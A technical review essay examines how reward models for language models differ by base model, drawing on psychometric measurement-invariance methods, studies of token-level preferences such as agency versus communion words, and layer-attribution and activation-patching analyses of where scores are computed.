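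If two reward models' scores differed only by a multiplier and by a constant for each prompt, subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt would remove the constant, and rescaling would remove the multiplier, leaving identical results. Any difference that remains after both steps comes from how the models score particular items.

### Items that work differently

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents at the same overall level, but from different groups, tend to answer it differently. One way to look for it, which Leitgöb and colleagues describe, adds a term for group membership to the factor model:

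x = ν + Λη + Bg + ε

Here g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If an item's coefficient in B isn't zero, the groups differ on that item by more than their true levels explain. This version detects shifts in intercepts but needs an extra interaction term to detect differences in loadings.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used about a hundred language models as respondents. The items were maths problems from a benchmark called MGSM in 11 languages, and general knowledge questions from Global MMLU in seven. Their simplest model gives the chance that language model i answers question j correctly as

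P = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

where θ is ability and b is difficulty. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, and the same indeterminacy, since adding a constant to all the abilities and difficulties changes nothing. To put English and, say, Swahili on one scale, Dhar and colleagues used anchor items, the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. Then they tested whether the other questions became harder or easier than the anchors implied. The instability turned out to come from particular questions that shifted in translation, not from an effect on a whole language.

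More complex versions of the statistical model also estimate how sharply each question separates strong language models from weak ones, which is the counterpart of a loading. On a measure of agreement between languages that runs from 0 to 1, the difficulties of the maths problems scored 0.53, while these separation values scored only 0.19. Within each language, estimates from two halves of the set of language models agreed well, so noise is unlikely to explain the difference. This result fits poorly with the usual sequence of levels, in which researchers establish equal loadings before they turn to intercepts. It also suggests that translation can roughly preserve the questions' order of difficulty while changing how well each one separates strong models from weak ones.

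The study had a hundred respondents and used the same ones in every group, and a comparison of reward models by base model would lack both advantages. The anchor method could still be useful with only two reward models. Suppose model A scores correct answers 4 points above gibberish and model B scores them 0.04 points above. Multiplying B's scores by 100 makes the two gaps equal. If A then scores flat statements 1 point above hedged ones and B scores them 3 points above, the two models treat hedging differently relative to gibberish. The method's weak point is the choice of anchors, which assumes that both models penalize gibberish equally.

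A psychometrician would call the result on hedging a biased item if the test was supposed to measure overall response quality, but for an interpretability researcher that result may be the finding. Whether a difference counts as an error therefore depends on what the scores are supposed to measure, which researchers need to decide before comparing the models.

### When every item shifts together

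DIF tests can't find a shift that affects all the items equally, but reversed items can. A neuroticism questionnaire might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A neurotic person agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while a person who tends to agree with everything agrees with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer as

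x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the scale, θ the trait, k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, and b is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale. The bias acts like a shift in every intercept. Averaging over many items, half the difference between the ordinary and reversed answers gives the trait relative to the midpoint, and half their sum, minus m, gives the bias.

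Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 language models and compared them with 20,993 people. Some items were reversed, so that agreeing with them indicated less of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the ordinary items should score low on the reversed ones before any rescoring. The correlation between the two averages was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, depending on the trait, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in language models. Bias toward certain answers regardless of an item's content accounted for 81–90% of the variation between language models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. More capable models tended to be less biased, but they still showed some bias. A researcher who used only ordinary items would have found consistent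 differences between the models and mistaken them for personality.

Reversed items need careful scoring. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared language models with Lithuanian employees on four work-related questionnaires. They had to rescore their earlier audit, reversing the models' answers to the 13 reversed items before comparing them with people's. The audit's main conclusion held, but the ranking of the models changed.

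For reward models, a prompt that asks for the worst thing ever can serve as a reversed item. In 2026, Christian and colleagues used 27 prompts of this kind and 27 that asked for the best. Their main result, on words for achievement and for relationships, reversed with the prompt, as a real difference in values would. So did the result for words about care. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the Gemma and Llama groups went in the same direction under both kinds of prompt. Perhaps one group scores those words higher whatever the question is. The 2025 study had found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens, so word frequency might contribute. Without the negative prompts, all these results would have looked like differences in values.

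### Whether psychometrics fits neural networks

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate a test on a defined population of people, and its items may not measure the same quantity, or any quantity, outside that population. Trott's worry about what population the existing models represent applies here too. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, but many were derived from the same few pretrained ones. It is also unclear whether one model corresponds to a person or to a whole population.

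The early evidence supports them. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings from language models' answers differed greatly from those for people. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), the standard personality model produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution at all for GPT-4, although it didn't fit people well either. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 language models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores. That component partly reflected how readily models attribute inner experiences to themselves and partly how socially desirable the answers were. Two models' scores on an empathy questionnaire may therefore differ for reasons that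 have little to do with empathy.

Sühr and colleagues object to borrowing human traits, but they want researchers to test invariance between AI models too. Their example is MMLU, a benchmark with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average score, but concluding that its general intelligence had increased would be absurd. The objection to borrowing human traits applies less to reward models than to chatbots taking personality tests, because developers train reward models to predict human preferences and nobody has to assume that they have a personality. It applies more strongly when researchers describe a reward model's word rankings with categories from human psychology.

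Another reply is to build tests for language models from scratch, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does. It cites a 2023 experiment in which three language models took a human personality test. The human factor structure fitted their answers very badly even where the answers looked consistent, so consistent answers alone wouldn't validate a new test. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) instead conditioned language models on trait values drawn from human data. The simulated answers matched the human factor structure at 0.85–0.87 on new items, compared with 0.99 between two halves of a human sample. This shows that language models can reproduce much of a human structure when somebody supplies it, but not that they have that structure otherwise.

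Researchers also disagree about how much invariance to require. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, notes that the human survey index it builds on isn't invariant across countries either. Christian Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance requirements. He and his colleagues argue that the tests penalise the measures on which countries differ most, and that a measure should be judged by whether it predicts other differences between countries. Their opponents reply that such predictions already assume comparable scores.

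For reward models, researchers can avoid this circularity by training two copies of the same chatbot, each with a different reward model, and counting how often each one hedges or how many words it uses. Those counts have the same units whatever the scale of the reward models' scores. Training the chatbots takes far more compute than scoring a list of texts, and the result also depends on the chatbot and the training settings, so this method makes most sense as a check on a few important differences.

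## How the base model shapes what a reward model prefers

Since preference training is short, some of what a reward model rewards may come from its base model rather than from the people whose preferences it is meant to predict. If so, a finding about a Llama-based reward model might not hold for a Gemma-based one, even when one developer trained both on the same preference pairs.

The most direct evidence comes from an Oxford-based group. In 2025, Christian and colleagues compared ten open reward models by exhaustive token search. In 2026, Christian and colleagues asked a more specific question about the same ten, then trained new reward models from different bases to find the source of the differences.

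### What recurred in ten reward models

For the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues chose nine models from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and added the highest-ranked model with only 2 billion parameters. The largest model had 27 billion. Each model scored its vocabulary as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever, and to versions that replaced "greatest" with "best" and with "worst".

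In all ten models, the scores for "greatest" had a positive skew, meaning that most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the average. The skew ranged from 0.07, which is almost symmetrical, to 1.76. It varied even between two releases of one model, dropping from 0.88 in the first version of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.07 in the second.

Most of the models also separated positive words more finely than negative ones. Christian and colleagues took ratings of words' emotional tone from a published word list and measured how steeply the models' scores rose as the tone became more positive. When the question asked for the "greatest" thing, the slope was steeper among positive words in eight of the ten models, and with "best" it was steeper in nine. When the question asked for the worst thing, the models on average separated negative words more finely, but only five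 of the ten did so individually. Christian and colleagues see a possible safety problem, because asking annotators which of two responses is better, as developers usually do, may leave reward models less able to tell a bad response from a terrible one.

Frequent words tended to score higher than rare ones. Because positive words are more common in English, Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for tone.

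| Question | Models in which frequent words scored higher | The same, adjusted for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

They suspect that the base model's knowledge of word frequency has leaked into the reward. The adjusted figures support this better for "worst" than for "best", where tone seems to account for much of the original effect. "Greatest" and "best" also mean nearly the same thing, yet the adjusted counts are five and two. Counting the models that pass a significance threshold is a crude way to pool results, though, and a few models close to the threshold could produce this gap.

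### What differed

The later work builds on a contrast between two small models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest scores to "LOVE" and "felicity", followed by more spellings of "love" and words like "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest, ahead of "LOVE", "LIFE" and "imagination". Across the ten models, the two families do seem to differ, but less than this pair suggests. Some spelling of "love" came first in eight of the ten, including four of the six based on Llama. "Freedom" made the top twenty in three of the Llama-based models and in none of the Gemma-based ones.

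The lowest-scoring tokens varied more. In the small Gemma model they were mostly slurs and words for violent crimes, and in the small Llama model they were mostly fragments of program code. The base models are a more likely source of this difference than the preference training, because both models had the same preference data, as Christian and colleagues pointed out in 2026. They had earlier thought that training for harmlessness had shaped the Gemma model more, and that training for helpfulness had shaped the Llama model more. In other reward models, the lowest scores went to "Syria", "Crimea" and "Venezuela" in Skywork's Llama model, and to both "Republicans" and "Democrats" in ArmoRM.

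Some models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people. Adding a token's scores for "best" and "worst" shows which tokens are poor answers to both questions. In the small Gemma model, the lowest totals included "Africans", "Asians", "Hispanics" and "whites", and in the small Llama model "gays", "Muslims" and "Mexicans". "Muslims" scored badly as both the best and the worst thing ever, so the model seems to penalize any mention of the group rather than only favorable ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in safety data, which would teach a reward model to penalize them in any context. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the same developer, however, the lowest totals went mainly to Chinese words and to English ones like "whereas".

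To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two topics from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items from about 12,500 visitors. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. The researchers measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two models therefore put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the visitors did so for about 65%.

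The visitors put "Universe" first, while its average rank in the models was 320. "Black people" came about 200th for the visitors and 6,591st on average for the models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first as the greatest thing ever, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so 0.29 is a poor measure of how badly reward models represent people. The 0.55 is easier to interpret because every model had the same task, and it shows that even highly ranked reward models aren't interchangeable.

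*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven other reward models also had a mixture of shared and individual preferences. Elle had the models score the possible answers to opinion survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.05 between citizens and non-citizens. In a separate test, the models' stereotypes about social groups were inconsistent.

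The conversion into percentages makes the differences in overall agreement hard to interpret. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would push its percentages towards 0 and 100 without changing which answers it prefers. The shared ranking of groups is less affected by this problem, but it may not reflect shared opinions either. A group with evenly spread answers would match any model with fairly even percentages fairly well. Elle also co-wrote the 2026 study, so this evidence isn't quite independent.

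### How much of the agreement comes from the base

Christian and colleagues also tried to explain why some pairs of reward models rank tokens more alike than others. Ten models form 45 pairs. For each pair they calculated τ on the "greatest thing" scores, then used regression to predict it from four similarities. Two of these were 1 or 0, depending on whether the models had the same base and the same developer. The other two were closeness in number of parameters and closeness on the leaderboard, each calculated as

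closeness = 1 / (1 + difference).

Two models in neighbouring places on the leaderboard thus get 0.5, and two that are nine places apart get 0.1.

Each similarity predicted τ on its own, and sharing a base model explained 27% of the variance. When all four were in one regression, leaderboard closeness had nearly all the explanatory power, and sharing a base was no longer significant at the 5% level. The best-fitting version kept only leaderboard closeness (weight 0.69) and shared base (weight 0.05), which together explained 80% of the variance. Christian and colleagues concluded that the base matters beyond what leaderboard performance explains.

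Neither 27% nor 0.05 is a good estimate of the base's effect. The 27% also includes the effects of other factors that correlate with the base in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth on the leaderboard, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion. The 0.05 may be too low because a reward model's rank depends partly on its base, so controlling for rank removes some of the effect the regression is supposed to measure.

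The weight of 0.69 may also be inflated. Christian and colleagues describe entering the whole table of correlations into the regression and don't mention leaving out the diagonal, where each model is paired with itself. There, τ and every similarity measure equal 1. For two different models, leaderboard closeness is never above 0.5 and averages about 0.15. If the diagonal stayed in, leaderboard closeness would get a large weight even if it didn't predict how similarly two different models rank words. The analysis is best read as a description of these ten reward models, among which those with the same base tend to rank words more alike. It doesn't identify which words are responsible.

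### Agency and communion

In 2026, Christian and colleagues looked for a pattern in the words using two categories from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated word lists for both.

They also expanded the three questions of the 2025 study to 54. The 27 positive questions combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good") with three endings such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for a one-word answer. The 27 negative questions asked about the worst thing in the same way. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the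 negative questions. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation) were between 0.40 and 0.43. For two bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group is above one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

The difference between the two families is relative, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

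Using 54 questions reduces the effect of quirks in wording, but the questions are close paraphrases of each other, and the idea being tested came from the same ten models. A chance difference between the four Gemma-based models and the six Llama-based ones would probably show up again. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for evidence outside this sample, in the base models and in newly trained reward models.

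### The same difference before preference training

The researchers first tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are language models with no reward head. For each question, they ranked agency and communion nouns by the probability the model assigned to each as the next token. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed on the negative questions. The versions without chat training showed the same interaction. The difference therefore goes back at least to pretraining, when the models learned to predict ordinary text.

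To search the whole shared vocabulary, they treated the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward. The plain log-ratio of the probabilities works badly here because of tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose a scrap of code has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama. Its log-ratio is 6.9, while a word that rises from 20% to 60% gets only 1.1. They therefore weighted the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

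score = ½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p),

where p is the probability in Gemma and q the probability in Llama. The word now gets 0.44 and the scrap of code practically nothing. As a check, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words like "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the formula picked out all ten when they compared the copy with the original.

In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score of all the shared tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. Christian and colleagues then compared three sizes of Gemma 2 with Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap mostly grew with model size, so the difference is less likely to be peculiar to small models. However, the scores give more weight to words the models are likely to say. The extremes therefore mainly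 show that the two families have different favourite answers to this question, not that agency and communion are the biggest difference in what they value overall.

### Training reward models from two bases

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Christian and colleagues changed only the base. They trained the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B as reward models on the same data and with the same settings, using LoRA and the Bradley–Terry loss. Each model made two passes through Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, which took 9,578 steps of 16 pairs each. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps, had every copy score each token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing" question, and compared the ranks of the agency and communion words that both vocabularies contain.

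The gap between the models was widest in the first copies, narrowed over the next few, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. Among the words that moved most, the Gemma-based model raised agency words like "choice" and lowered communion words like "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data thus pulled both models towards a common ranking, but they stopped before they reached it. By step 4,000, each model's ranking already closely resembled its final one, with a τ of about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma. Some of this levelling off may have occurred because the training updates shrank over time, as they often do.

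To find out whether more data would help, they repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the pairs made little difference, but it took about 100,000 of them to mitigate the gap. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, because every run made two passes over its data. But in the Skywork run the gap stopped shrinking long before the end, which suggests that more steps on the same pairs wouldn't have been enough.

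This design rules out the preference data and the training settings as the source of the difference, leaving everything that distinguishes the two bases, including their pretraining text, chat training, vocabulary and size. The figure of 100,000 pairs is much less certain because it comes from one question, one pair of value categories and two small models. Christian and colleagues used fixed random seeds and don't report repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the gap would vary by chance. Training all the weights instead of LoRA's small additions might also erase more of the base's influence.

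### When more data did not close the gap

Christian and colleagues also applied the same training to a third base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The resulting reward model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Training on the Skywork data didn't narrow its distance from the Llama-based model and may have widened it slightly. The gap remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. So the amount of data that brings the Gemma-based and Llama-based models together isn't enough for every pair of bases. Christian and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

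The gap also persisted in models that another group trained on far more data. In 2024, Rui Yang and colleagues developed generalizable reward models (GRMs), which, unlike ordinary reward models, keep the layer that predicts the next token. A regularizer, an extra term in the training loss that discourages some kinds of change, preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text. Yang and colleagues trained Gemma- and Llama-based GRMs on about 632,000 pairs, then on Skywork's data with the standard loss. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap in agency and communion between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models.

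The regularizer could plausibly be why the gap persists, since it requires the model to stay good at producing its base's text, which limits how much training can change what the model inherited from its base. But nobody has trained the same bases on the same 632,000 pairs without it. The GRM result therefore shows that a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the gap closes, but not that regularization keeps it open. The two small models in the original comparison that put "LOVE" and "freedom" first are also both GRMs. If regularization preserves the base's preferences, that pair would exaggerate how much ordinary reward models differ.

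### Beyond one-word answers

Reward models rarely score one-word answers in practice, so it matters whether the base model also affects scores for longer ones. In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for high- and low-scoring phrases by starting from a string of tokens and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. The results resembled those for single tokens. For example, the three-token search for the greatest thing ever arrived at "LIFE" with some punctuation. But the only reward model they name for these searches is the small Gemma model. The searches suggest that its preferences carry over to longer phrases, but they don't show whether the difference between Gemma and Llama also carries over.

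The best evidence on ordinary responses comes from the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), which reports that reward models rank text written by their own base model, or by a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models do. The pattern appeared for Llama, Qwen and Tulu, another family of open models. It remained when the reward models were grouped by training data, but the data also had an effect. Models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork's data did. Fein and colleagues likewise found that reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models.

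A reward model's scores may still partly depend on the probability its base model assigns to the text. This could explain three different effects, namely the preference for the base model's own writing, the preference for communion or agency, and the higher scores for frequent words. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether the base model's log-probabilities predict the reward model's scores after controlling for response quality. If they do, researchers could estimate part of what a new reward model will prefer from its base model alone.

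The closest independent parallel to the training experiments is a study of chatbots. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined how language models balance honesty and kindness. In a typical test, a friend has baked a cake that deserves one star, and the model picks one of eight replies, such as that the cake was "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight a model gives to being informative, to making the listener feel good, and to appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

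One experiment fine-tuned two bases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two preference datasets with two training methods, and tested all eight combinations at regular points during training. The weights the models gave to being informative and to the listener's feelings changed most in the first quarter of training. The Qwen models gave more weight to being informative than the Llama models did throughout, whatever the dataset or method. As expected, HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness, increased the weight on the listener's feelings, and UltraFeedback, which emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on information. But neither dataset made the two bases converge, much as in the reward model experiments.

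Murthy and colleagues are cautious about ranking these influences, and their experimental design justifies the caution. One of the two training methods, DPO, learns directly from preference pairs. The other, PPO, uses scores from a reward model, which was ArmoRM in every run. ArmoRM's own training data include parts of both datasets, so the datasets were less distinct than they look in the half of the combinations that used PPO. The results could therefore understate how much the choice of data matters relative to the choice of base model.

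## Where in the network the reward is computed

Two reward models can prefer the same responses and still compute their scores in different parts of the network. Methods for locating these parts seem to give conflicting results. When Nadaf split the scores of Skywork and ArmoRM into contributions, much of the reward seemed to come from the last few layers, but activation patching often pointed to earlier ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) also found that the neurons that track a response's style are mostly in early layers. Much of the disagreement arises because these methods measure different things, and some probably also comes from how Nadaf lined up the two texts for patching.

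### Splitting the score by layer

Attribution works because the final hidden state h is a sum. It consists of the last token's embedding e, a list of numbers that depends only on which token it is, and the outputs of every attention sublayer, a, and every MLP, m. With L layers,

h = e + Σ (aᵢ + mᵢ), summed over i = 0, …, L − 1.

Multiplying by w splits the score into one attribution for the embedding and one for each sublayer:

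score = w·h + b = w·e + Σ (w·aᵢ + w·mᵢ) + b.

Nadaf also follows the running total. Stopping after layer ℓ gives a provisional score, and for a preference pair the provisional gap is

Δ(ℓ) = w·h_chosen(ℓ) − w·h_rejected(ℓ).

Δ(ℓ) equals Δ(ℓ − 1) plus layer ℓ's contribution to the gap, so the running total and the list of attributions are two summaries of the same numbers. If both point to late layers, they count as a single piece of evidence.

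The derivation leaves out the normalisation that Llama and Gemma models apply between the last layer and the reward head. This step divides h by s, the square root of the average of its squared entries. It also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, but researchers can fold those constants into w. The actual score is therefore w·h/s + b. Since s depends on all the sublayers together and differs between responses, the score is no longer a simple sum of separate contributions from each sublayer. Suppose w·h is 30 for one response and 24 for another, while s is 10 for the first and 6 for the second. Without b, the scores are 3 and 4, so the response with the larger w·h gets the lower score. Nadaf projects the intermediate states without normalising them, and reports that normalising at every layer hardly changes the depth at which the gap forms.

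### How deep the preference forms

Nadaf ran this analysis on each model using about 695 preference pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the average depth at which the gap reached half its final value, the standard deviation of that depth across pairs, and the average size of the final gap. A depth of 1 is the end of the network.

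| Domain | Skywork, depth | Skywork, final gap | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In a 32-layer network, a depth of 0.90 is around the 29th layer and 0.64 is around the 21st. Nadaf interprets Skywork's uniform depths as a sign of a single preference mechanism near the output, and attributes ArmoRM's earlier, more varied depths to its 19 outputs and its gate.

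The ArmoRM figures may also be partly noise. Domains with smaller final gaps have earlier depths, from safety (gap 0.10, depth 0.78) down to correctness (gap 0.02, depth 0.64). This would happen if the running total fluctuated through the network, because a fluctuation can easily exceed half of a very small gap. Four domains are too few to be sure, and Skywork doesn't show the same pattern. But ArmoRM may be especially prone to this problem, because Nadaf used the average of its 19 output directions, which could make the measured gap tiny even where the model's real scores clearly differ. ArmoRM's gate gives both responses in a pair the same weights, so a researcher could compute the right direction for each pair and repeat the measurement.

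Attribution gives similar results. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in nearly every pair, whereas a sublayer picked at random would be among them in about 31 of 200. In Skywork, the layer 30 MLP made the top ten almost as often, in 195 to 197 pairs, and the layer 29 or 28 MLP came third with 186 to 193. ArmoRM's runners-up made it much less often. The layer 30 MLP was in the top ten in 139 helpfulness pairs and 152 correctness pairs, and on safety pairs the layer 30 attention sublayer came third with only 101. Nadaf concludes that by this measure the reward signal in both models is in the last three MLPs, which fits Skywork well but seems too strong for ArmoRM.

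Nadaf also compared the ten sublayers that contributed most in each domain, dividing the number that two domains' lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was about 0.88 in Skywork and between 0.50 and 0.58 in ArmoRM, depending on the domain. These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, since any two domains share nine or ten of their top ten sublayers in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM. A high overlap also doesn't show that one mechanism handles every domain, because the last layers may contribute a lot to any score.

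Both models come from the Llama 3 family, so the similar result for the last MLP is not direct evidence about Gemma-based reward models. Nadaf proposes repeating the analysis on Skywork's Gemma-based models and expects preferences to form later in larger networks.

### Why patching gave a different answer

Attribution measures what a sublayer adds to the score, but not how the score would change if the sublayer behaved differently. A sublayer can add little and still supply information that later layers depend on. To test this, Nadaf patched each of the 64 sublayers in turn from the rejected response into the preferred one, and calculated the rank correlation between the sizes of the sublayers' attributions and their patching effects.

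| Domain | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |

These numbers would be close to 1 if attribution were a good guide to a sublayer's importance, but four of them are negative. However, each number comes from a single preference pair, the first in its domain, as Nadaf acknowledges. Patching all the sublayers for one pair took about 30 minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for attribution. The p-values are calculated with the 64 sublayers as the sample, so they don't show whether another pair would give the same result. The choice of statistic also matters. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary correlation is +0.42, probably because of one or two extreme sublayers.

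On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest patching effects came from the MLP of layer 0 (30.31 points), the MLP of layer 1 (11.53) and the attention sublayer of layer 0 (6.09). On the correctness pair, the largest came from the attention sublayers of layers 11, 9 and 14 (13 to 16 points each). According to Nadaf, the network can do without a late MLP because parallel paths compensate, but nothing later can repair damage to an early layer.

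A large effect in layer 0 probably does not show where the reward is computed. Replacing every embedding in the preferred response with those of the rejected response would amount to swapping the texts. The score would change by the full difference between the two responses' scores, which would show only that the score depends on the text. Patching the first MLP is nearly the same, because its output this early in the network depends mainly on the token at each position.

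An effect of 30.31 points is too large to come from swapping the texts. A complete swap changes the score by exactly the gap between the two responses' scores, which averaged 6.4 points for helpfulness pairs, so the patch had nearly five times the effect of an average swap. More likely, the patch mixed the two texts incoherently. The embeddings still came from the preferred response, while the MLP's output came from whatever word was at the same position in the rejected one. No real text would produce that combination, so the resulting score may not mean much.

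The late layers have a different problem, which arises when the two texts differ in length. Nadaf's software copies activity from the rejected response into the preferred one, position by position from the start, and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activity. Patching the last MLP then can't change the score, because the reward head reads only the last token and no later layer can carry the change there. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives activity from the middle of the rejected response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the outputs of standard reward models are largely incoherent at intermediate tokens and become meaningful only near the end. The patch compares the ends of the two responses only when their lengths match.

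For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60 points. Only the normalisation comes between it and the reward head, so no later layer can compensate for a change in its output. Replacing that output with the one from the end of the rejected response should therefore change the score by a similar amount. But Nadaf reports effects near zero for the late MLPs that dominate attribution. Redundancy can't explain a near-zero effect for the last MLP, so the patch probably missed the last token. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that late layers are unimportant.

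Attribution can be a poor guide to which components causally affect a model's output. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examined 64 open models that evaluate text. Most were judges, language models prompted to choose the better of two answers, and nine were reward models with scalar heads. The researchers knocked out components in 41 judges and five reward models and compared the effects with attribution. In the judges, the rank correlation was 0.31, and attribution peaked at layer 30 while the causal effect peaked at layer 18. About 82% of the biased effect they studied in the judges reached the verdict through other components, and attribution doesn't count such indirect effects.

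In the reward models, the correlation between attribution and causal importance was 0.32. An earlier analysis gave about 0.97, but a check with randomly chosen heads showed that this figure was an artefact. Attribution therefore seems to be a poor guide to causal importance beyond Skywork and ArmoRM too, although the negative correlations found in those two models did not appear with this method.

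### Neurons that track style

Shinoda and colleagues wanted to reduce reward models' style biases without retraining them. They studied five features of a response: its length in characters, its number of paragraphs, its exclamation marks, its bold text, and the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt. Their two reward models were FsfairX, built on Llama 3, and a 2-billion-parameter GRM, built on Gemma 2. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they calculated the rank correlation between each feature and each neuron's activation at the last token.

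For each feature, Shinoda and colleagues then looked at which layers contained the 500 neurons with the most positive correlations and the 500 with the most negative. In both models, most of these neurons were in early layers, except those for overlap in FsfairX. They suggest that the exception may come from FsfairX's training data, which included a summarisation dataset, because summaries repeat many words from the text they summarise. The neurons that tracked length were mostly in the part of the attention sublayer that determines what the last token attends to, and those that tracked the other features were often in the MLPs.

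Finding the same pattern in a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model is more informative than finding it in two models from the same family. But a neuron can track length perfectly and have no influence on the score. Rank correlation also ignores how much a neuron's activation changes, so a tiny but consistent change counts as much as a large one. In the first few layers, the last token's state probably contains little information about the response's meaning, and crude properties such as length may account for much of the variation. In deeper layers, these properties may be mixed with so much other information that no single neuron tracks them closely. So early layers may be where style is easiest to isolate rather than where it affects the score most.

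Shinoda and colleagues also obtained some causal evidence by fixing the activations of the selected neurons at their median values, so that differences in style could no longer affect the score through those neurons. An automated search chose how many neurons to fix for each feature, trying 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations. The numbers it chose were very different for the two models.

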